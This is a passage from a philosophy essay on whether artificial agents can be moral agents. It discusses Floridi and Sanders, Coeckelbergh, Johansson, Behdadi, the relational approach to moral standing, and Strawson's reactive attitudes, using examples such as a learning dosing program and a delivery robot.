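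Whether the dosing program is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. A nurse reviewing a month of records sees that the program gave 4 milligrams for a pain score of 6 in the first week but 5 milligrams for the same score in the fourth. At her level, the program has changed its rule, so it is adaptable. It also passes the other two tests and can harm a patient, so at that level it is a moral agent.

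An engineer looking at the code finds a table of doses and an instruction to raise an entry by half a milligram whenever that dose does not ease the pain. The instruction has stayed the same all month, and only the numbers in the table have changed. At her level the program is not adaptable, so it is neither an agent nor a moral agent. The amount the patient has received, 21 milligrams in four hours, is the same under either description.

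### Which part of the definition depends on outcomes?

Outcomes define only the word "moral", while the three tests for agency concern how the system changes, at a chosen level of description. The nurse and the engineer can therefore agree about every outcome and still disagree about whether the system is an agent.

Suppose another manufacturer trains a dosing program on the records of a million patients, then locks its table before selling it. The locked program could kill a patient just as easily as the one that keeps learning. But the nurse would never see it change its rule, so even at her level it would not be an agent. Floridi and Sanders therefore start from features of the system, as Himma does, but they choose different features.

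However, the outcome-based part makes moral agency depend on the system's surroundings. Suppose the hospital connects an exact copy of the learning program to a training dummy, so that the copy cannot give anybody an overdose. If "can cause good or evil" refers to what a system can do in its actual surroundings, the original may be a moral agent while the copy is not. Floridi and Sanders would then have to reject the principle that beings with the same capacities are either all moral agents or all not. If it refers to what a system could do in any possible surroundings, the copy is a moral agent too, but so is almost every other agent.

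Floridi seems to prefer the first reading. He says that many artificial agents are not moral agents, and that Menace could become "morally charged" if someone used it as the opponent in a computer game and its bad play deprived people of a real challenge. But his 2013 version of the criterion also gives some support to the second reading. It defines evil as an increase in "metaphysical entropy", meaning the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists. Since he gives everything at least a little moral value, an agent that can delete a file can do some evil, even though he calls it silly to treat erasing a file as a moral crime in itself.

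The sociologist Bruno Latour and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek rely on effects in a different way. For them, artefacts are moral through what they do to people. Latour describes how engineers give a speed bump the police officer's job of making drivers slow down. Verbeek discusses ultrasound scans in pregnancy, which can reveal a possible illness in the fetus and so leave parents with a decision they would not otherwise have faced. In his view, moral agency belongs to people and technologies in combination, and the scanner does not have intentions like a person's.

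Neither of them requires an artefact to learn or to change by itself, so Coeckelbergh can object that their approach covers speed bumps, which nobody wants to hold responsible. Verbeek could reply that he is only saying the bump shapes what people do, not holding it responsible. But a traditionalist can agree with that and simply say that the bump belongs to the moral universe.

The objection does not apply to Floridi and Sanders, because a speed bump is neither autonomous nor adaptable. The email filter is a harder case for them, because it learns and can hide an important message. Floridi is willing to call it morally bad when it filters too many messages wrongly, but most people would say only that it works badly.

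### Purpose, intention and freedom

One objection Floridi considers is that artificial agents are not moral agents because they have no goals. He replies that we could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the tests, and that some artificial agents would pass. He leaves this requirement out because he also wants to describe the moral effects of groups and organisations without having to find a purpose behind them.

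Another objection is that artificial agents do not mean to do what they do. Floridi answers that nobody has direct access to an agent's mental states, so an analysis should rest on what people can observe. He argues that whether the agent has intentions matters only later, when we ask whether it is responsible. This shows that intentions are hard to verify, but not that they are irrelevant. We cannot see that Ruth, the shopkeeper, intends to return the ten pounds either, yet we can infer it from what she says and does.

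He adds that a consequentialist would still regard human beings as moral agents, meaning sources of well-being or harm, even if she described them as zombies with no mental states. But that definition would also include floods, which cause harm. Johnson also pointed out that even utilitarians address their advice to beings who can choose.

Floridi replies to the objection that artificial agents are not free by saying that they are non-deterministic, meaning that their present state does not fix what they will do next. He adds that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Menace is non-deterministic because its operator draws beads at random, but a random draw is not a free choice. The second part of the reply assumes that artificial agents choose, which the objection denies. Under Floridi's own method, whether an agent is non-deterministic also depends on the level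 of abstraction, since the engineer can use the table to calculate the next dose even if the nurse may find it unpredictable.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi thinks only one objection is strong, which is that artificial agents cannot be responsible for what they do. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame them, but he argues that we can identify the source of a good or evil action without deciding whether it deserves praise or blame. The source of an action is accountable for it, but responsibility also depends on intentional states. The dosing program is therefore accountable for the overdose but not responsible for it.

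He gives three examples of moral agents who are not responsible. Parents tell small children that they have done something good or bad before the children are old enough to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog saves a missing person, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother after trying hard to avoid both.

Oedipus is the least helpful of these examples. He can deliberate, choose and understand that killing one's father is wrong, so he meets every traditional condition for moral agency. He is not responsible for killing his father because he did not know who the man was. His case shows only that moral agents are not responsible for everything they do, which leaves open whether something that could never be responsible for anything can be a moral agent.

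A critic can answer the example of small children by saying that parents are teaching them to become moral agents. Floridi expects this reply and turns to the dog, which will never become responsible. The critic can accept that the rescue was good and that the dog brought it about, but deny that this makes the dog a moral agent, since rain that ends a drought also does good. Floridi would answer that rain, unlike the dog, is not an agent. His case then depends on whether interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough to make a cause of good a moral agent, and the example of the dog does not show that they are.

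The word "accountable" also causes confusion, because in ordinary English an accountable person has to answer for what they have done. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) reports Floridi and Sanders' view that artificial agents could be accountable for moral action, and then calls this a "strong claim about moral responsibility", which is the claim Floridi and Sanders were trying to avoid.

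Floridi thinks accountability has practical consequences. People can censure an artificial agent by monitoring and modifying it, by disconnecting it from other systems, or by deleting it without a backup. He notes that antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. He also finds that almost all the rules for individual conduct in a professional code for computer scientists, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, make sense for artificial agents.

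But he compares re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river that floods. People do that without considering the river a moral agent. A traditionalist could likewise call the dosing program the cause of the overdose and have someone repair it.

### The critics of 2008 and Floridi's replies

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) argue that choosing a level of abstraction cannot settle whether computers are moral agents. They see the debate partly as a contest over how people should understand computer systems that behave independently. They warn that some levels of abstraction hide the people who build and run these systems. For questions of agency or responsibility, they want descriptions that keep a system connected to those people.

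For example, the nurse's level for the dosing program includes pain scores and doses, but no observable for the doctors who set the limit or the engineer who wrote the instruction about half-milligram steps. Someone who investigated the overdose only at that level would find the program but not the doctors or the engineer.

Floridi's method allows an investigator to combine several levels. He also says that calling an artificial agent accountable does not relieve its creator of responsibility. Parents may be to blame for how their son turned out, but they will not go to prison if he becomes a serial killer in his thirties. Similarly, engineers are responsible for what they design and how they design it, even if they are not accountable for what it does.

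This comparison conflicts with his definitions. He says nobody can be responsible for something without being accountable for it, yet he describes the parents as responsible but not accountable. The simplest fix is to say that the parents are both accountable and responsible for the son's upbringing, but not for the murders. But then the engineer would be responsible only for designing the dosing program, not for the overdose. Johnson and Miller could reasonably object that this holds her responsible for too little, particularly if she had been careless and could have foreseen the overdose.

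In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the method of levels and use it against Floridi and Sanders. They argue that a program with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent. This is only a limited challenge, because such a program is not adaptable at the designer's level, so Floridi and Sanders would not call it an agent at that level either. The two sides disagree about whether the designer's level should override the user's. Grodzinsky and colleagues also argue that the designer of a program that can rewrite its whole table would keep a strong moral responsibility for it, even if the program met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Floridi and Sanders can accept this too, since holding a program accountable does not remove anyone else's responsibility.

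Floridi objects to giving the designer's level priority. He says that if a program stopped being a moral agent whenever we could trace its behaviour to its design, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that human beings are not moral agents either. Grodzinsky and colleagues could answer that nobody designed the human brain, but this reply would rely on the agent's origin, as Johnson's independence argument does.

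A traditionalist has a better answer, which is that neuroscience might explain how Ruth deliberates without showing that she doesn't, just as explaining digestion does not show that nobody digests food. Floridi cannot say the same about adaptability, because he holds that Menace stops being adaptable when we look inside the boxes. He could instead say that the beads explain how Menace adapts. Menace would then still be an agent after we opened the boxes, and a program's agency would no longer depend on whether its users could read the code.

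He does not take this route. In 2013 he still maintains that nothing is an agent independently of a level of abstraction, and he challenges critics to propose a better one. He thinks those who appeal to freedom or intentionality explain autonomous agency by something even more obscure. That may be a fair complaint against some traditionalists, but Grodzinsky and colleagues propose a definite level of abstraction, the designer's view, and a table of instructions is not obscure.

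## What does it mean to ground moral agency in human relations and experience?

Floridi and his critics disagree about which description of a program's workings should determine whether it is a moral agent. In his 2009 article, Coeckelbergh argues that mind-based and system-based accounts both wrongly assume that philosophers can have full access to what goes on inside something. He starts instead from how people deal with one another and with machines, and asks when these dealings justify treating something as a moral agent.

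### Virtual responsibility

On the traditional account, only conscious beings that choose freely are moral agents. Coeckelbergh first objects that this account is hard to apply, because people must establish that something is conscious and free before they hold it responsible, and nobody can observe another being's mind. He imagines a robot that commits mass murder. Without proof of its mental states, he says, the traditional account leaves the robot outside the moral sphere altogether.

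People don't ask each other for proof of consciousness or free will. Anyone who often wondered whether his wife was a robot or his colleague a zombie would seem mad. We presume that other people act freely and can answer for what they do. When courts have to decide whether a murderer was responsible, they reconstruct the crime and what led up to it, and try to see it as the murderer and the victim saw it. They don't search the murderer's mind for free will.

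Coeckelbergh's argument therefore has three steps:

1. Nobody can observe another being's mental states.
2. People are still justified in holding one another responsible, and they go by how others appear to them in interaction.
3. So people are also justified in holding a non-human responsible, to the extent that it appears free, rational and aware.

He calls this responsibility "virtual" because it depends on how the agent appears, regardless of what it is really like. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, stops, says that it saw her and should have waited, and then slows down at the next crossing. If the robot seems to the people around it to have chosen to hurry past her, and to understand why that was wrong, they may hold it virtually responsible for her injury.

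Coeckelbergh's account is normative as well as descriptive. He thinks that some ways of perceiving and reconstructing an action are better than others, and that people should ascribe responsibility in proportion to the features that appear, using as their model a free, self-conscious and rational agent with moral sensitivity and imagination. His account therefore keeps the traditional capacities, but as features that something must appear to have.

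In 2009 he thought that no robot passed his test. He expected that some robots would soon appear to act on mental states, but not that they would appear to choose freely, apply moral principles or imagine themselves in someone else's place. Until one did, people should blame users and designers for the harm robots caused, and those humans would have to show that they were not responsible. That verdict could change under his test as robots changed. Some programs can now discuss a moral dilemma and apologise for bad advice, which brings them closer to the appearance he described, although users may still not experience them as free.

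Virtual responsibility calls for virtual blame, in which the robot has to appear unhappy when people reproach it but does not have to suffer. Coeckelbergh doubts that punishing robots in this way would do much good. It might satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but he thinks it would probably make society less humane.

He also says people should not "really" punish a human to whom they ascribe only virtual responsibility. This is hard to apply, since a prison sentence really does hurt the prisoner. More modestly, he says courts should be very careful in judging people because they have only appearances to go on.

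Coeckelbergh claims to widen the class of "others" rather than the definition of moral agency. That describes his test fairly, because the robot has to look like a moral agent of the traditional kind. But he also suggests that if people began to treat humanoid robots as moral agents, philosophers would have to rethink the concept. Himma holds that we need to know what free will is before we can build it into a machine, whereas Coeckelbergh expects philosophers to understand free will better once they have built or imagined machines that seem to have it.

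### Johansson's test

In *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010), Johansson proposes that we judge whether robots are moral agents by the same criteria we use for humans. She says we should look at a person's behaviour and listen to their reasons to tell whether they understood the situation. A robot that does as well as a human in a moral version of the Turing test should, in her view, count as morally responsible for its actions.

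Johansson and Coeckelbergh would often reach the same verdict, but for different reasons. Johansson's "as if" approach keeps the traditional mental conditions and accepts observable signs as evidence of them. Coeckelbergh wants people to stop asking whether the conditions are really met. If the delivery robot's apology turned out to be a recording that plays after every collision, Johansson could say that the apology was misleading evidence of understanding. Coeckelbergh could withdraw his verdict only because the robot now appears different to people who know about the recording.

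Johansson supports her proposal by imagining a human mind transferred into a computer and aliens who turn out to be robots. It would be strange to stop holding the transferred person responsible just because she now runs on a computer, or to excuse the aliens once we learned what they were made of. She also argues that nobody can decide who really understands a moral situation and who merely handles the words correctly.

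Philosophers disagree about how much such a test can show. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing is sufficient for acting morally but not necessary. A machine that acts morally could still fail, for instance because it is bad at explaining itself. *When is any agent a moral agent?* rejects a single decisive test. It defines moral agency as the context in which people can appropriately hold a particular agent responsible, so the circumstances matter as well as the agent's performance.

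### Other minds and machines that learn from people

Writers on moral agency draw different conclusions from the fact that we cannot observe other minds. Johansson concludes that we should accept the same evidence from robots as from humans. Coeckelbergh concludes that people may ascribe responsibility without settling what mental states the other has. *Do others mind?* goes furthest, rejecting mental states as a requirement for moral agency and replacing them with a functional account. But a condition can be necessary even if it is hard to check, as the discussion of Floridi showed. The problem of other minds is therefore a better reason to change what evidence we accept for moral agency than to change its definition.

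Even as an argument about evidence, it leaves out what people know about each other beyond how they appear in the moment. When Ruth, the shopkeeper, apologizes for giving the wrong change, her customer knows that she has a brain and body like his own and that she grew up among other people. He also knows from his own experience that regret can lead to an apology, so he can reasonably think that her apology has a similar cause.

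A conversational program has neither this constitution nor this origin. It has learned from an enormous amount of text by people, many of whom apologised because they were sorry. It could apologise in the same words as Ruth because it has learned how people apologise, whether or not it regrets anything.

Suppose that 80 per cent of people who regret a mistake apologise, and so do 20 per cent of those who don't regret it. An apology is then four times as likely from someone who regrets the mistake. An observer who first thought regret and no regret equally likely should be 80 per cent confident, after the apology, that the person feels regret. Now suppose that a program would apologise 95 per cent of the time if it felt regret and 90 per cent of the time if it felt nothing. Its apology is only about 1.06 times as likely with regret as without it, so the same observer should be only about 51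 per cent confident that the program feels regret.

The figures show that the program's apology is weak evidence of feelings, but they do not rule feelings out. A denial would also be weak evidence, because if engineers had trained the program to say that it has no feelings, it would say so whether or not it had them. Better evidence would have to come from behaviour that learning from human text does not readily explain.

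A defender of appearances could answer that children also learn to apologise by imitation, since parents make them say sorry long before they mean it. But we don't take those first apologies as good evidence of remorse either. We begin to trust a child's apologies as she grows up, partly because we know she is human and that humans usually come to feel remorse.

Johansson's aliens are a better reply. It seems right to hold them responsible even though they don't share our constitution, which shows that a similar body is not necessary. However, unlike a trained program, the aliens did not learn to give moral reasons by copying ours. If they arrived with their own ways of apologising and making amends, imitation could not explain why these resembled ours, and moral understanding would be a more natural explanation. The transferred human mind also differs from a trained program, because the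 computer reproduces the mind of someone who already understood moral reasons.

Coeckelbergh does not claim that the robot has a mind, so he could accept that the program's apology is poor evidence of regret and still hold the program virtually responsible. But the comparison with human beings would then give him less support. Customers may be justified in blaming Ruth partly because her appearance is good evidence of what she thinks and feels. If so, their justification does not extend to a program whose appearance is much poorer evidence of thoughts and feelings.

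He could also count what people know about the machine's training as part of how it appears to them. People who know that a program learned its apologies from text often experience those apologies differently. This would make the account more plausible, but a judgement that was supposed to rest on interaction would then also depend on a fact about the machine's origin.

### Taking part in a responsibility practice

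On the practice-based account, a moral agent has to take part in what Behdadi, in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, calls a "moral responsibility practice", and not just look like a moral agent. The idea goes back to P. F. Strawson's work on reactive attitudes, but Behdadi applies it to animals and, in later work, to artificial agents.

In one of Behdadi's examples, someone shoves you in the back while you are queuing in a cafeteria. You say "ouch" and give him a disapproving look, in effect asking him to explain himself. He looks surprised and raises his open hands, and you understand that it was an accident. He violated your expectation about how people should treat you, you reacted, and he responded to your reaction, without either of you having to state a moral principle.

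To take part in such exchanges, someone has to be able to do several things:

- recognise the group's norms and come to follow them for their own sake;
- react when others break them;
- understand other people's reactions to what they themselves have done;
- respond intelligibly, for example with an excuse or an apology.

Behdadi finds these abilities in several theories of human responsibility. Michael McKenna compares blame to a move in a conversation, which the person blamed can continue by explaining or apologising. Maureen Sie compares moral life to traffic, where people follow most norms without paying attention. They exchange blame and reasons mainly when something goes wrong, and this is how they tell one another what is allowed.

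The account distinguishes excusing an action from exempting an agent. Someone with an excuse can still be a moral agent. The man in the cafeteria has an excuse because he did not mean to push you, but he is still a participant whom you could blame on another occasion. A complete exemption rules out moral agency, and people ordinarily exempt a baby in this way because it cannot yet take part.

#### Dogs at play

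Behdadi argues that dogs and some of their wild relatives have responsibility practices of their own. A dog invites another to play by lowering its front legs and keeping its back legs straight, a movement called a play bow. During play, stronger dogs often bite less hard than they could. If a dog named Jethro bites his partner Zeke too hard, Zeke stops and may cock his head. Jethro bows again, which Behdadi interprets as a sign that he meant no harm, and the game can continue. Other dogs avoid or chase off those that keep breaking the rules, but they are lenient with puppies.

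A sceptic would say that a dog that looks guilty beside a chewed newspaper may have learned only that chewed newspapers lead to scolding, and that Jethro may have learned only that bowing keeps a game going. Behdadi replies that fear of consequences does not fully explain the behaviour, because dogs usually keep to the rules even when they are much larger than their partners and have little to fear. This suggests that they have internalised the rules.

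Behdadi adds an evolutionary argument. People and dogs both live in groups and need to cooperate and limit conflict. Their practices serve this purpose and, Behdadi argues, depend on similar abilities to recognise norms, adopt them and respond to violations, so the likeness is more than superficial. One could still doubt that the rules of a game are moral rules, since chess players also follow rules and object when others break them. Behdadi would answer that play teaches animals norms about harm and fairness that they may apply elsewhere in group life.

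Coeckelbergh's relational account depends on how a dog appears to us, and he doubted that pets appear to most people as moral agents. Behdadi's depends on what the dog does with others, who may all be dogs, so the two accounts can classify the same dog differently. Behdadi leaves open how far a dog can also take part in human practices.

#### Degrees of participation

On Behdadi's account, an individual is a moral agent to the extent that it takes part in practices such as blame, so moral agency can be partial in several ways. A six-year-old may understand blame for hitting her brother but not for breaking a confidence. Someone may also take part in one role more than another. According to *The Moral Addressor Account of Moral Agency*, people participate both as targets of blame and as sources of it, and some of those who are usually exempted from blame may qualify as sources. For example,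 a small child who is too young to deserve much blame can still protest angrily when an adult breaks a promise to her.

In *Blame as participant anger* (2024), Behdadi makes a similar case for young children, adults with late-stage dementia and animals. On this view, blame is an emotion that communicates something to its target, so it need not be a considered judgement.

Capacity-based accounts, like the practice-based account, can treat moral agency as a matter of degree. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) rejects a fixed threshold but describes moral agency in terms of capacities for moral knowledge and self-control. A traditionalist can therefore accept that a dog or a child has some moral agency without making that agency depend on a practice.

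#### Programs as participants

In *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, Behdadi (2024) argues that the practice-based account makes it more plausible to ascribe moral agency to AI systems, and that people should weigh the consequences before ascribing or withholding it. A conversational program can already give reasons in words, which is what dogs find hardest. If a user complains that the program revealed a private detail to a colleague, it can explain what happened, apologise and suggest how to put things right.

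It is less clear that the program has internalised the norm. Behdadi's evidence for dogs was that they follow rules consistently, even when breaking them would carry little risk. A similar test for the program is whether it keeps private details to itself in other conversations, when nobody is likely to notice and no one has just reproached it. If it apologises today and reveals another secret tomorrow, its apology was not part of a working exchange. The evolutionary argument does not apply to programs, because they did not evolve in groups that had to share food and avoid fights.

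The account also needs to specify whether moral agency requires actual participation or only the ability to participate. Suppose Ruth is shipwrecked and spends the rest of her life alone. If moral agency requires actual participation, she might stop being a moral agent on the island, even though she can still feel guilty about how she treated her sister. Behdadi's article often refers to participation itself, but *Nonhuman Moral Agency* defines moral agency as the competence to participate, and by that definition Ruth remains a moral agent.

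The second definition is more plausible, but it brings the account closer to the traditional one. Competence is something Ruth has, and it includes understanding norms and responding to reasons. The practice still determines what she has to be competent at, but a traditionalist could agree that many of these abilities matter and ask why they should matter only because a practice requires them.

A further objection is that following norms and answering blame are not enough for someone to deserve blame, because deserving it also depends on acting for the right kind of reason, with control and knowledge. Behdadi replies that blame can be justified by its effects, such as teaching individuals to become competent members of the group. Behdadi also cites research suggesting that people make many moral judgements automatically, and that the reasons they give afterwards often don't match what moved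 them. Himma's view is compatible with these findings because it requires only the capacity to deliberate, which people can have even if they seldom use it. A traditionalist who required conscious deliberation before every action would exclude much of human conduct.

### Why moral standing needs a separate argument

Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel are also the best-known defenders of a relational approach to moral standing, often called the "relational turn". This approach concerns who can be wronged, not moral agency.

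Gunkel and Coeckelbergh oppose what they call the "properties approach". Someone who takes this approach decides that a certain property is sufficient for moral standing, then determines whether an entity has moral standing by checking for that property. For example, anything that can suffer has moral standing, dogs can suffer, and so dogs have moral standing. The leading theories of moral status share the assumption that it depends on mental states of some kind, which Köhler calls "Orthodoxy".

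*The Moral Standing of Machines* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) questions whether we can base moral standing on properties such as the capacity to suffer. We cannot directly observe whether something can suffer, and we have no "Book of Values" in which to look up whether suffering is the property that matters. Coeckelbergh adds that this approach fails to make sense of how people behave. For example, some elderly people stroke and talk to Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, although they know it is a machine. Calling this a mistake does not explain what the robot means to them.

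In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that the properties approach also gets the order wrong, because people first respond to someone as a being who matters and only afterwards look for properties that justify the response. They also point out that powerful groups have used properties such as rationality to exclude others from moral consideration.

Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that how we relate to something depends on its properties, so the relational approach is implicitly a properties approach. Sven Nyholm accepts that people often respond before they reason, but thinks that mental properties still help determine which response is appropriate. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to exclude properties. They consider properties as they appear within a relationship, because they think we have no access to what a thing is in itself.

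This reply answers Sætra's charge better than it answers Nyholm's point. People may respond before they reflect, but that doesn't determine which reasons are good. For example, a parent may comfort a crying baby before thinking about whether the baby is in pain, but if the crying comes from a doll, the parent has a good reason to stop.

Even if the case against the properties approach succeeded, it would not by itself explain what moral agency is. *The Moral Standing of Machines* treats agency and standing together as two kinds of moral status. But moral agency places demands on the entity itself, rather than on those who deal with it, as moral standing does. A community can decide to protect a river and treat polluting it as a wrong to the river, but it cannot make the river a moral agent by deciding that the river ought to keep promises, because a river cannot make any.

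To extend the approach to agency, its defenders would have to show that being treated as a moral agent can help something become one. This is plausible for children. A father who asks his daughter why she pushed her friend helps her learn to give reasons and to consider them before she acts. Something similar might be true of a program that changed its conduct in response to criticism, but not of Paro, which stays the same however people talk to it.

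Mistakes about moral patients and moral agents also have different consequences. Someone who wrongly treats Paro as a moral patient cares for a machine that cannot benefit, while one who wrongly treats the delivery robot as a moral agent may blame it and overlook the company that set its speed.

One argument leads directly from moral standing to moral agency. Behdadi's *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* accepts that the two concepts are distinct, but argues that we have some normative reason to ascribe a degree of moral agency to every moral patient, although other reasons may outweigh it. That reason would apply to dogs and infants, but it would apply to a robot only if someone had first shown that the robot can be wronged.

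### Relativism

Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio object that the relational approach has no fixed criteria for moral standing, and so may lead to inconsistent judgements in different places. The objection also applies to agency. Suppose two towns use the same model of delivery robot. Residents of one town greet the robots, scold them and accept their apologies, while residents of the other regard them as carts. If a robot knocks someone over in each town, the appearance-based account may justify holding only the first robot responsible, even though both work the same way.

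Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that moral status can lack fixed criteria without being arbitrary. It becomes a social fact within a community, so individuals cannot change it as they please, and their shared language limits what they can sensibly say about it. They also appeal to ethical pluralism, the idea that communities can share norms while interpreting and applying them differently. Two towns, for example, might agree that anyone who carelessly causes an injury should answer for it, but disagree about whether a robot can be careless.

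These replies show that relational judgements can be stable and open to discussion, but not that they are correct. In a society that denied moral standing to enslaved people, that denial was also a stable social fact with a language to go with it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to condemn such exclusion, so they need a standard that does not depend on what the society accepted, such as the claims of the people it excluded. Their idea that meeting another being can make a moral demand on us before we have classified it does not provide that standard. In the case of the two towns, one group experiences such a demand when it meets the robot and the other doesn't, and the idea gives no way to tell which group has missed something.

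The practice-based account offers a fuller answer, because participation depends partly on what the participant does. If a village put a pig on trial for injuring a child, the pig would not become a moral agent, since it could not understand the charge or answer it. Enslaved people would not cease to be moral agents if their masters refused to listen to their reasons, since they would still have the competence to give reasons and would do so among themselves. This answer depends on defining moral agency by competence, because the masters could take agency away if it required acceptance into the dominant practice.

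### Manufactured appearances

Companies decide how their robots look and speak. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that we can give artificial agents whatever mask we like, and says we will probably give them our own, or that of animals that remind us of babies. If appearance is enough for virtual responsibility, a company could make its delivery robots seem responsible by giving them sad eyes and a regretful voice. It would have a financial reason to do so, since people who blame the robot may be less inclined to blame the company.

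Coeckelbergh does not see the designer's role as an objection. He says that if designers create the illusion of moral agency in characters in virtual worlds, people are justified in holding those characters virtually responsible. He could add that sad eyes are not enough, since the robot must also appear to choose freely and to understand what it did. People can also ask whether the robot appears to share responsibility with others, so holding it virtually responsible need not excuse the company.

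That last reply works only if people can see the company's part in what happened. The pedestrian sees the robot apologise, but not the meeting where managers decided it should cross the road faster. An account based on appearance should therefore require people to find out who made the robot, what they made it do and why, before they decide whom to blame. This fits Coeckelbergh's view that some reconstructions of an event are better than others, though the traditionalist will say they are better because they come closer to the truth.

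A company can also fake some of a robot's participation, for example by programming it to answer every complaint with an apology. But if the robot then drives more carefully wherever pedestrians are at risk, including places where nobody has complained, the complaint has changed its behavior as well as the impression it gives. People then have a reason to keep complaining to the robot, though this does not establish that the robot deserves the blame. If the company can undo the change overnight with a software update, people have at least as much reason to complain to the company.

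## Was moral agency already tied to human relations before machines?

The practice-based account takes its main idea from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture about human beings. Strawson argued that we cannot understand moral responsibility without considering how people feel when others treat them well or badly. Many philosophers have since explained responsibility by the practice of holding people responsible, most of them without robots in mind. The objection that newer accounts change the concept starts from the claim that moral agency, by definition, depends on the agent's own capacities. If Strawson and his followers had already tied moral agency to human relations, that claim was open to dispute before anyone wanted to include machines.

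### Strawson on resentment

Strawson discusses determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, though he says he doesn't know exactly what the thesis is. The people he calls pessimists think that if it is true, nobody deserves blame. His optimists reply that blame and punishment would still be justified because they would still get people to behave better. Strawson agrees with the pessimists that this reply omits something vital about blame, but he thinks they turn to an obscure theory of free will to supply it when they could have found it in ordinary life.

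A man who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you just as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent it far more in the second case. People care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. They demand some goodwill, and they feel resentment when someone seems to have ignored that demand. They also feel grateful to a person who meant to help them, but not to one whose plans happened to benefit them.

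Strawson calls such responses reactive attitudes. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives them a general form in which x reacts to what x perceives or believes about the quality of y's will toward z. A customer who discovers that Ruth, the shopkeeper, has deliberately short-changed him is both x and z, and feels resentment. Another customer who saw it happen is x but not z, and feels indignation on his behalf. If Ruth feels guilty, she is both x and y. Strawson thinks these kinds of attitude belong together. Someone who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignant for anyone else would be a "moral solipsist", who saw himself as the only person with a claim on other people's regard.

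Behdadi's distinction between excusing an action and exempting an agent goes back to Strawson's account of the pleas that can stop people from resenting an injury. "He was pushed" and "He didn't know" are excuses, while "He's only a child" is an exemption. Strawson also exempts people with severe mental disorders and, temporarily, people under great strain ("He wasn't himself").

When we exempt someone, we stop taking the participant attitude toward him, which is the attitude of people involved in a relationship with each other. We take the objective attitude instead, and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We may still fear him, pity him or even love him, but we cannot resent or forgive him, and can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People sometimes look at ordinary adults this way too, for example to escape the strain of a difficult relationship,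 but Strawson thinks nobody could keep it up toward everyone.

This gives Strawson an answer to the pessimists. We take the objective attitude toward someone because he is, say, deluded or incapable of guilt, not because we have found out that his behaviour was determined. Determinism could not imply that everybody is like that. We can ask whether a particular person deserves our resentment and improve our standards for deciding, but Strawson says the practice as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. He compares it with drawing conclusions from experience, which people can learn to do better but could not give up.

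### Being responsible and being held responsible

Ruth is responsible for short-changing the customer if and only if she is a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute that followed Strawson can accept this. They disagree about which half of the sentence explains the other:

- On the response-independent view, Ruth is a fitting target of resentment because she is responsible.
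- On the response-dependent view, Ruth is responsible because she is a fitting target of resentment.

The response-independent view is much more popular. David Brink and Dana Nelkin hold it, and treat reactive attitudes as evidence that someone is responsible. Gary Watson and others have found the response-dependent view in Strawson, though he never states it as a formula. Philosophers often call it his "reversal" of the usual order. Alvarez, in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*, warns that some of the ideas inspired by Strawson's lecture distort it.

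Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, says that Strawson more or less just asserts the view, and tries to argue for it by comparing blame with amusement. He lists things that people find funny, including a friend's impression of a film actor, Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano up a long flight of stairs, and Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, and looks for what makes them all funny.

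Shoemaker concludes that the only relevant feature funny things share is that they merit amusement. They can't be funny just because people tend to laugh at them, since we can sensibly say that a popular comedian is not funny. Some theorists say that funny things share a property, such as incongruity, that makes amusement appropriate whatever anybody feels. But a Dalí painting is incongruous and may only baffle us, while a piano that slips from someone's grip and crashes down the stairs is funny without being incongruous. The falling piano has many properties that do not depend on us, but they make it funny only because human beings have a sense of humour that responds to them.

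Shoemaker thinks at least one familiar kind of responsibility works in the same way. On his view, someone we resent may not be responsible, because we can resent people who don't merit it, just as we can laugh at something that isn't funny. The analogy is open to doubt because the things people resent have more in common than the things they laugh at. Strawson himself says that resentment responds to ill will or indifference, and a defender of the response-independent view could say that this is the common property. Shoemaker's best reply is that not all indifference counts. We don't usually resent a stranger's indifference to our taste in hats, for example, and it may be impossible to say which indifference matters without mentioning what people fittingly resent.

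Another objection, from Shawn Wang, is that people's responsibility varies by small degrees, which reactive attitudes are too coarse to register. Carty replies that human emotions are fine-grained enough, and uses the example of children who gradually become responsible. In Strawson's earlier account, parents compromise between training a child and resenting or thanking her as they would an adult, and they keep shifting toward the adult attitudes as she grows up.

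### What a fitting target must be able to do

The response-dependent view is incomplete until someone says when resentment is fitting. Three influential answers all appeal to something the target can do.

In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Watson treats blame as a form of moral address. When the customer reproaches Ruth, he makes a demand that makes sense only if she can understand it. This explains why we exempt small children, who cannot yet fully understand such a demand. But if blame is an attempt to reach someone in moral terms, it may not reach the cruellest people, whom we most want to blame. Watson's example is Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and seemed to care nothing for any moral demand. Watson also describes the abuse Harris suffered as a child, which leads people to feel sympathy for him while still being horrified.

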